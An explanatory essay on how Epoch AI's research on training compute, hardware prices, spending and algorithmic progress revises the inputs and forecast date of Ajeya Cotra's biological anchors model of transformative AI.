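# How Epoch AI's research on compute and algorithms revised the inputs of the biological anchors forecast

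## The biological anchors model and its four inputs

The biological anchors model forecasts the year in which an AI developer could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra (2020) set out the model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft written while she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In the post announcing the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the particular estimates as "very much in flux", but many people relied on them anyway. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a survey of the sources people defer to on when TAI will arrive, in which Cotra's report ranked second, after "inside view".

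Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, gathers data on the computation, hardware, algorithms and money behind AI systems. Between 2022 and 2024 it measured three of the four inputs to Cotra's forecast, and its *Direct Approach* proposed another way to estimate the fourth. In 2022 Anson Ho also wrote a guide to Cotra's report for Epoch AI, *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*, which condensed more than 200 pages into a set of diagrams.

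Cotra asked when one project could afford to train one transformative model, which is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. She defined such a model as a neural network so capable that many copies running at once would have the effect of an Industrial Revolution. In practice, she had in mind annual economic growth rising from about 3% to about 30%. Ho defends this narrower question by arguing that training a single giant model is a brute-force method, and that someone may well find a cheaper one first. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound on when TAI will arrive.

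The model also treats computation, or compute, as the main constraint on AI progress. Training compute is measured as a total number of FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Ho justifies this choice partly by pointing out that researchers had proposed many successful network designs decades before they had the hardware to make them competitive. But Holden Karnofsky argues in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary from 2021, that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the relevant task. Any of these could prove harder than buying chips.

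Four inputs turn the question into a date. A project can afford the training run in a given year when

*dollars it will spend × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020 ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms.*

The first two factors multiply to give physical compute. Multiplying that by the third factor, the gain from better algorithms since a reference year, gives effective compute. Cotra expressed the right-hand side, the compute requirement, as a probability distribution. The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution below the effective compute a project could buy by then.

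### Six anchors for the compute requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not directly measure how much computation one would take. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has no single answer, so she used six, which she called anchors. In the table, 1e28 means a 1 followed by 28 zeros.

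| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP, Ho | Median FLOP, Cotra | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network; horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e32 | 1e31 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same; 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same; 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 1e38 | 20% |
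| Genome | Brain-scale processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 3e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six estimates are too low | – | – | 10% |

Ho's medians differ from those in Cotra's text in three rows, by a factor of ten for the short and long horizons and a factor of three for the genome. These differences are small compared with the factor of 10^13 between the lifetime and evolution anchors, but they can still move a forecast date by some years.

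The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's computation, perhaps 1e15 FLOP per second, by the roughly 1e9 seconds in 32 years, which gives 1e24 FLOP. That was only about ten times what DeepMind had used in 2019 on AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra thought the figure was far too low because existing models need much more data than a person does, and human artefacts tend to take more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She therefore raised the median by three orders of magnitude. She also reasoned that if 1e23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, so for all the anchors she ruled out everything below that level and discounted everything up to 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and pushed its median to 1e28.

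At the high end, the evolution anchor multiplies the 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by an average population of 1e21 animals and by 1e4 FLOP per second for each animal, roughly that of a nematode worm, to get 1e41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the alternatives that critics had offered. One converts the solar energy reaching the Earth into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency, which gives 1e45 FLOP. Another simulates the whole planet at the level of molecules, which gives 1e60. Their own preferred upper bound uses the human body's rate of turning energy into computation and is about 2e40. The choice between these estimates is close to arbitrary, but it affects only a tenth of Cotra's distribution.

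Most of the weight, 65%, sits on the three neural network anchors. Here Cotra supposed that a transformative model would run at about 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. Scaling up the designs of 2020 to that size gives about 3e14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training cost follows from

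*training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α*

where *F* is FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters. The last term is the number of data points that training requires, each of them one horizon long. Cotra estimated *K* and α from experiments on how data needs grow with model size.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to a model made it better or worse at its task. Suppose the task is to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. A few seconds of play would show almost nothing about whether a change had helped. It would take about an hour of watching the model learn, so the horizon is about 3,600 subjective seconds.

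To estimate the cost of this example, Cotra assumed a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters, running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With *K* at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6e10 data points. At an hour of observation per data point, training takes 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, which in her view explained why nobody had done it. (Her printed working raises 1e11 to the power 0.8, but her total requires 3e9 instead.) The cost is proportional to the horizon, so if the task called for a year of observation instead of an hour, the same model would cost nearly nine thousand times as much.

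Cotra used the same example to argue against the genome anchor. A mouse genome holds about as much information as a human one, some 7.5e8 bytes. If training cost depended on genome size, training a model that quickly picks up new games would have cost a couple of million dollars. Cotra considered the absence of such models substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

For TAI itself, she thought any horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but the model was much less useful than a person in almost any job built on language. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution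 presumably selected for that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, and researchers might need feedback over similarly long periods to select for it in a machine.

However, human feedback can reward behaviour whose benefits come only later, as when adults praise a child for brushing its teeth. Long tasks may also break into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay without training on whole essays. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, and it still beat human players because its very strong close combat made up for its mediocre strategy. Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found this part of the biological anchors model the most contentious, and he judged that it erred on the conservative side.

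Cotra's attempt to average over skills of different lengths shows that the effective horizon is poorly constrained. The calculation assigns a fraction *q* of the training data to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains to skills ten times longer, and so on. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to more than four years.

### What a project could afford

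The other three inputs are trends. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and Cotra assumed that this compute halves every two to three years. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown (2020), found that it halved about every 16 months for image classifiers. She chose a slower rate because researchers on image classification could work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure, let alone optimise, the compute needed to train a transformative model. She also capped the total gain, at two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, rising to five for the evolution anchor.

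Cotra acknowledged that this estimate was thin, writing that of the four components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reproduces the passage at length. She expected many readers to want a different rate, and some to want a faster one.

According to Ho, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She assumed that willingness to spend would double every two years after 2025 until a single training run cost 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a limit she set by comparison with megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The projections begin in 2025 because she expected a rapid scale-up before then and slower growth afterwards.

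A rough calculation combines the four inputs. The median medium-horizon training run needs 3e34 FLOP. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra called optimistic for 2020, that would have cost 3e17 dollars, thousands of times the yearly output of the world economy. By 2045 the price has halved ten times, so a dollar buys 1e20 FLOP. Spending is limited to 1% of the US economy, which after growing by 3% a year is about $440 billion, and it reaches that limit by 2045 if it was about half a billion dollars in 2025. Physical compute is therefore about 4e31 FLOP. Better algorithms contribute at most a factor of 1,000 under this anchor, and if they halve the compute needed every two years, they reach that maximum by 2040. Effective compute in 2045 is then about 4e34 FLOP, just above the requirement.

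The ceilings matter as much as the rates. While algorithms, spending and hardware are all still below their limits, effective compute grows tenfold in about two and a half years. Once algorithms and spending reach their limits, growth comes only from cheaper hardware and a growing economy, and a tenfold gain takes seven or eight years. At that slower rate, the tenfold difference between Ho's long-horizon median and Cotra's could shift the forecast by most of a decade.

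Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the forecast looks more certain than it should because Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but entered price and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values. Astral Codex Ten endorses this objection.

### The forecast and Ho's guide to it

Together, the inputs give a probability of about 8% that a transformative model becomes affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 for her own median to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and too low in the long term, because researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

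Ho's guide takes all of this as given and proposes no new value for any input. It explains how each number depends on the others and identifies the assumptions that matter most: that compute will still be the bottleneck a decade later, that a brain's history is informative about a machine's training, and that trends in price and spending will continue. It also repeats Cotra's judgement that the horizon length is the largest uncertainty.

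Ho did make one correction, to OpenAI's *AI and Compute* analysis, a source outside the report. The analysis had overestimated the growth of training compute, as Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had found in Epoch's own count of training runs. There was evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the analysis, and Ho took this as a reason for caution about any forecast that extrapolates from a few years of data to 2100.

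## Growth in training compute, hardware prices and spending

Because physical compute is spending times FLOP per dollar, the growth of training compute tests Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending together. To compare trends, a doubling time converts to yearly growth as

*growth per year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months).*

Cotra forecast that after 2025 the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and spending would double every two years. A dollar would then buy 1.32 times as much computation each year, and spending would grow 1.41 times a year. Together, these would make training compute grow about 1.9 times a year, doubling every 13 months. She expected much faster growth before then, so data from before 2025 can test her starting point but cannot refute the slower growth she forecast afterwards.

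### Measured growth in training compute

For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, chosen for citations, historical importance or an advance on earlier results. When a paper did not report a system's training compute, they estimated it from the size of the network or chip time. They expected most estimates to be right within a factor of two. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time.

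| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5x |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3x |
| Large-scale | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3x |

The large-scale trend best matches Cotra's question, because she forecast the most expensive run of each year. Its central estimate is higher than her later rate of 1.9x per year (a doubling every 13 months), but it is based on only 16 systems, so the interval is wide enough to include her rate.

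All of these figures are far below the one in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, where Amodei and Hernandez (2018) found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year, based on 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months when they limited their own data to roughly the same years, so the difference is mostly due to the period chosen. That period starts with ordinary research systems and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, which used far more compute than anything before them. The largest training runs then barely grew for several years, and GPT-3 in 2020 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

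This could be a single trend that slowed down, or two trends, with a few rich companies starting a separate one in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends, partly because a single trend does not explain the stall after 2017. But they picked out the large-scale systems by eye and set the statistical threshold afterwards, and wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". Moving the threshold changed the large-scale doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

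Training compute later grew faster than the large-scale trend, which was at about 8e23 FLOP in early 2022 and, growing 2.3x a year, would have reached 1e25 FLOP three years later. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 1e26 FLOP, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x.

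Cotra expected similar growth through 2025. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased training run had already cost $2 million to $8 million, and she expected a $1 billion run by 2025. That implies spending growth of 2.6x to 3.5x a year. If hardware prices fell at the rate she assumed, compute would grow 3.5x to 4.6x a year, which overlaps the lower part of Epoch's range.

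### The price of computation

Most AI developers train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) used data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that the FLOP per second that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years, which almost exactly matched Cotra's 2.5 years. The rate was faster for GPUs common in machine learning research, doubling every 2.07 years, and slower for the best performers of each month, doubling every 2.95 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the machine learning rate was faster because research laboratories had moved to better cards over time, and they considered 2.5 years the more reliable figure.

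Cotra had reached the same number by expecting growth to speed up. She believed that the doubling time between 2008 and 2018 had been three to four years, and she expected a partial return to the faster growth of earlier decades. If Hobbhahn and Besiroglu are right, her forecast could hold without that acceleration.

Cotra's 2020 figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, carried forward at her assumed rate of prices halving every 2.5 years, gives 4e17 in 2025. In 2022 she raised the 2025 figure to 3.8e18, nearly ten times as much. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*: Nvidia's newer A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were getting about 50% of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Multiplied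 together, these changes give a factor of between 6 and 14. At her 2020 rate, prices would take about eight years to fall by a factor of ten.

Epoch AI has since measured the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies actually bought, weighting each chip by the money spent on it. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). This is faster than Cotra's rate, but the three years of data cover only one major change of chip generation. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheap compared with Nvidia's.

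Hardware price-performance at the end of 2025 fits Cotra's revision well. The average dollar bought about 9e10 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at half of peak speed for three years, that hardware would perform about 4e18 FLOP per dollar, not counting the cost of servers and networking.

Such comparisons depend on the number format, because chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits. Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, GPU performance grows 25-fold every five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) attributes much of that growth to mixing 16-bit with 4-bit arithmetic, and its own estimate of progress is little more than half as high. Epoch's 49% figure corrects for the number of bits. Cotra counted some of this gain, but only as one-off improvements of a factor of two from switching to 8-bit arithmetic and a factor of about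 three from moving data more efficiently.

Cotra caps the fall in hardware prices at six orders of magnitude, or about 1e23 FLOP per dollar, which would take 50 years to reach at her assumed rate. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives reasons to expect a limit sooner. Its model attributes almost all past progress to smaller transistors and more processing cores, and assumes transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres. The model predicts that transistors will stop shrinking around 2030 and that gains from extra cores will run out around 2033, when the best GPU will perform 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP per second.

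Epoch converts this limit to between 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP per dollar, which would be just below Cotra's ceiling, but the conversion seems to omit the price of the chip. A chip running at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP per second for three years performs 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP in total. If it costs $1,000, the limit is 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP per dollar, at least a thousand times below Cotra's ceiling. In other respects the model is too pessimistic, because it leaves out stacked chips and the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. Even so, present technology seems unlikely to keep halving the price of compute every 2.5 years much beyond the mid-2030s. Cotra thought optical computing or some other new hardware might take over, and she trusted her price forecast only until about 2040. The evidence so far supports her rate of decline, but her original price level was about ten times too high,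 and her ceiling is untested.

### Spending on the largest runs

*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Ben Cottier, gave Epoch AI's first estimate of spending. Cottier divided the training compute of each of 124 systems by the FLOP per dollar that the GPU trend implied at the time. The cost of the final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (3.1x) a year across all systems, but by only 0.2 orders of magnitude (1.6x) a year among 25 large-scale ones. He warned that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were unusually expensive and came early in the period, made later systems look less extreme.

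After adjusting for likely errors and an expected slowdown, Cottier's best guess was that a training run would cost $380 million in 2025 and that spending would then grow 1.6x a year. Spending would reach 1% of US GDP in about 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. This is close to Cotra's path but supports it only weakly, because Cottier took the 1% threshold from her report and based his adjustments partly on intuition.

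A better selection of models gave a faster trend. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They counted the cost of each run's energy and the value its hardware lost during training. By this method, costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew 2.5x a year, but were about twice as high for individual runs. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) put the growth at about 2.8x a year, and Epoch AI now puts it at 3.5x.

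In the latest figures, 3.5x from spending and 1.49x from better chips multiply to 5.2x, close to the measured 5x growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of that growth.

OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train on this accounting, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A developer must be willing to spend the larger sum, even though it can reuse the chips. Cottier and colleagues expected the first $1 billion run by the start of 2027, about two years later than Cotra did. The largest run Epoch knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. Servers and networking roughly double the cost of the chips, so at the prices above Grok 4 would have cost about $250 million on the mix of chips sold in late 2025, or a little over $500 million on Nvidia's older H100. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 therefore looks too high by a factor of two to four,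 unless a laboratory made a more expensive run without disclosing it. In 2022 she had already lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a second set of forecasts for the same inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Just over 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered each of the relevant questions.

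| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (revised) | 7e17 in 2024 | About 4e18 in late 2025, chips only |
| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years, 2023–2025 |
| Most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $40 million by March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months |

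(The 2.5-year doubling of spending is Hadshar's single figure for Cotra's whole path, which starts with a doubling every two years and slows later.)

Most of the gap in FLOP per dollar arises because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. To forecast spending, Cotra worked back from what a company would pay for a transformative model, whereas many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs.

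With the superforecasters' medians, including theirs for algorithmic progress, Cotra's model gives a median year of about 2090 instead of 2050. Their forecast of slow spending growth contributes more to that delay than any other input. Spending is also the input they have predicted worst, since GPT-4 passed their 2024 figure less than five months after the tournament closed. They forecast rates through 2050, so they could still be right about the later decades, but nothing since 2022 suggests that they will be.

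### Growth after 2025

Cotra's forecast that spending on the largest training run would double every two years applies from 2025, so there is little more than a year of evidence to test it. Total spending on compute has grown much faster so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they do not show the cost of any single run. But Cotra's forecast implies only about $1.4 billion for the largest run of 2026, under 4% of Anthropic's annualised spending.

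There are good reasons to expect growth in compute to slow, though. Part of it comes from longer training runs, which Astral Codex Ten counts as a separate factor that Cotra left out. In Cottier's accounting, a longer run costs more, so adding run length separately would count it twice. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, run lengths grow 1.4x a year and would reach a full year around 2029. Much longer runs seem unlikely. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

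The supply of chips is another limit. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of AI compute, which can continue only while other users hold much of that stock. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5x a year. Once a few laboratories use most of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as the supply does.

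Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in a project's scale adds about a year to building time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. If a training run cost one-twentieth of the price of its hardware, as GPT-4's did, the largest run in 2035 would cost about $50 billion, and a year-long run would cost considerably more. Cotra's path, which doubles spending every two years from $1 billion in 2025, reaches $32 billion in 2035. Her growth rate after 2025 therefore looks too low even with the delay, at least for the first decade. Her upper limit of 1% of GDP is untested.

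## Algorithmic progress and how far it moves the forecast date

Cotra's halving time of two to three years amounts to an efficiency gain of 1.3x to 1.4x a year, slower than her main source had measured. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known image classifiers and counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. Matching AlexNet meant having the right label among the top five guesses for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet could do this with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much compute. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months, or a gain of 1.7x a year.

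Cotra slowed this rate both because the benchmark was narrow and because halving the compute needed to train a transformative model might take separate advances in areas such as vision, language and motor control. A colleague's summary of an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

But Cotra's main source also contained evidence of faster progress. On a standard translation test, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. That means the compute needed halved every six months, although the comparison involves only two systems.

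### Fitting progress to published models

Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress without retraining anything. It started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added a yearly improvement to each term:

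*L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training data and *t* the number of years since a reference year. The other letters are constants, and *E* is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The preferred version sets *E* to zero because it could not be estimated precisely from the data. If *a* and *b* are positive, a newer model reaches the same loss with fewer parameters and less data.

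The halving times follow directly. The data term stays the same if *D* shrinks by a factor of e^(b·t/β), so the data requirement halves every (β/b) · ln 2 years. By the same reasoning, the parameter requirement halves every (α/a) · ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two rates of improvement add up:

*1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)*

With the paper's central values of 0.040 for β and 0.036 for *b*, the data requirement halves every nine months. With 0.068 for α and 0.004 for *a*, the parameter requirement halves about every twelve years. Together, these reductions halve the compute requirement in just under nine months. The total gain is more stable than its split between data and parameters, which is unreliable. Neither *a* nor *b* is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Anson Ho reports in *The least understood driver of AI progress*,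 a 2026 Epoch AI essay giving his personal views, that small changes to the fitting procedure can shift most of the gain to parameters.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on three standard collections of text. Their median estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year. They compared about 90 versions of the formula they fitted to the data, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also compared models of similar performance directly, which gave 6 to 15 months.

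Algorithms improved quickly but contributed less than scale. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. When the researchers compared pairs of models, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets. They warned against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally because no pair in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain from algorithms.

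Epoch's earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used the same approach on image classifiers and found a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and just reaches Cotra's range. The interval for language excludes both estimates, but Ho's essay gives a wider interval for language, recalculated with updated data, of 1.5x to 64x a year. The low end corresponds to a halving time of about 20 months, close to Cotra's fastest rate.

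### Whether AlexNet was too easy a target

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too slow because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target with no easy gains left, whereas frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. Later research had also shown that the measured speed of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

That tenfold range matches an appendix to the vision paper, but the appendix does not support the explanation. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, counting only the top guess, 7.5 months at 70%, 6.7 at 80% and 5.4 at 84%. It drops to 0.7 months only at 88%, and the best networks trained without extra data had reached about 87%. AlexNet scored about 63%, so Epoch's method gives less than eight months even at AlexNet's level, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. They also checked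 a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months.

Differences in method are a better explanation for the gap. The AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown retrained had a better starting procedure than the original, and nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly. Both facts make progress look slower than it was. Erdil and Besiroglu add that retrained networks benefit from modern software libraries, but this probably explains little, because faster libraries mostly save time rather than FLOP. The interval for vision is also wide enough that the gap could be noise.

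Cotra's adjustment accounts for as much of the gap between her halving time and Epoch's as her source does. She lengthened the source's 16-month halving time to a range with a midpoint of 2.5 years, which is 1.9 times as long. The 16-month figure is in turn 1.9 times as long as Epoch's estimate for language, 8.4 months.

### Selection bias and dependence on scale

Epoch's formula makes the quality of algorithms depend only on the date, as if every laboratory were equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the formula attributes some of their advantage to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if those laboratories use less data because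 they can succeed without it.

Whitfill simulated the effect of a correlation between data and the quality of algorithms, using the dates and dataset sizes of Epoch's models and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 lowered the estimated rate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. Stronger correlations produced errors of up to a factor of four. The size of the errors depends on how much laboratories differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

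Whitfill also roughly estimated the size of the error. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Epoch's fit gave 0.04. Since the rate of progress is *b* divided by β, Epoch may have overstated it about ninefold. If so, the data requirement would take around seven years to halve, and even Cotra's rate would be too fast. Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first pass. The calculation changes only β, but a new fit with a larger β would also change *b*. Ho's essay describes Whitfill's criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy in β themselves and attributed it to the size of their models, most of which fall in a range where steep and shallow scaling laws look alike.

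Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, multiplied to 21.7x, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9x more efficient than an LSTM. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total below 100x at small scale.

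The rest of the gain appeared only as models grew. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage widened with compute. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gain from switching to transformers was about 350x. A better balance between parameters and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another 3.7x. Together, these changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. That total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The extrapolation is long, from experiments using at most about 1e18 FLOP to training runs of about 1e22.

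The formula in Cotra's biological anchors model multiplies physical compute by the gain from algorithms as if the two were independent. If the gain grows with scale, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

Cotra's compute requirement is based on the algorithms of 2020, so it already includes the largest gain in the experiment, the switch to transformers. The other improvements multiply to a little under 10x. If they accumulated evenly between 2017 and 2023, the halving time was about 22 months, close to Cotra's assumption. That figure leaves out better training data and everything developers do to a model after its main training run, both of which have become more important since 2020.

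### Newer and faster estimates

Epoch's later work relies on benchmark scores, because loss on old texts is a poor measure of current models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then measured how far capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same algorithms and data, so this step largely avoids the problem that Whitfill identified. Ho, Denain and colleagues attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms and data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, but estimates based on the three families ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

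In his 2026 essay, Ho raised his best guess for algorithmic progress to 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This includes gains from training after the main run, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer. He was uneasy about the number because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. He attributes much of the gain to better data, and much of the rest to a few innovations that help more at larger scale. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at only about 1.6x a year when data and model size are fixed. The two figures should differ widely if Ho's explanation is right.

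*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates even faster progress. It tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute, and finds that the compute required halves every two months. But matching an existing model is easier than reaching its level first, because a small model can be trained on a larger model's outputs, and the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. The developer of the first transformative model would have no stronger model to learn from, so this kind of reduction has little bearing on Cotra's question.

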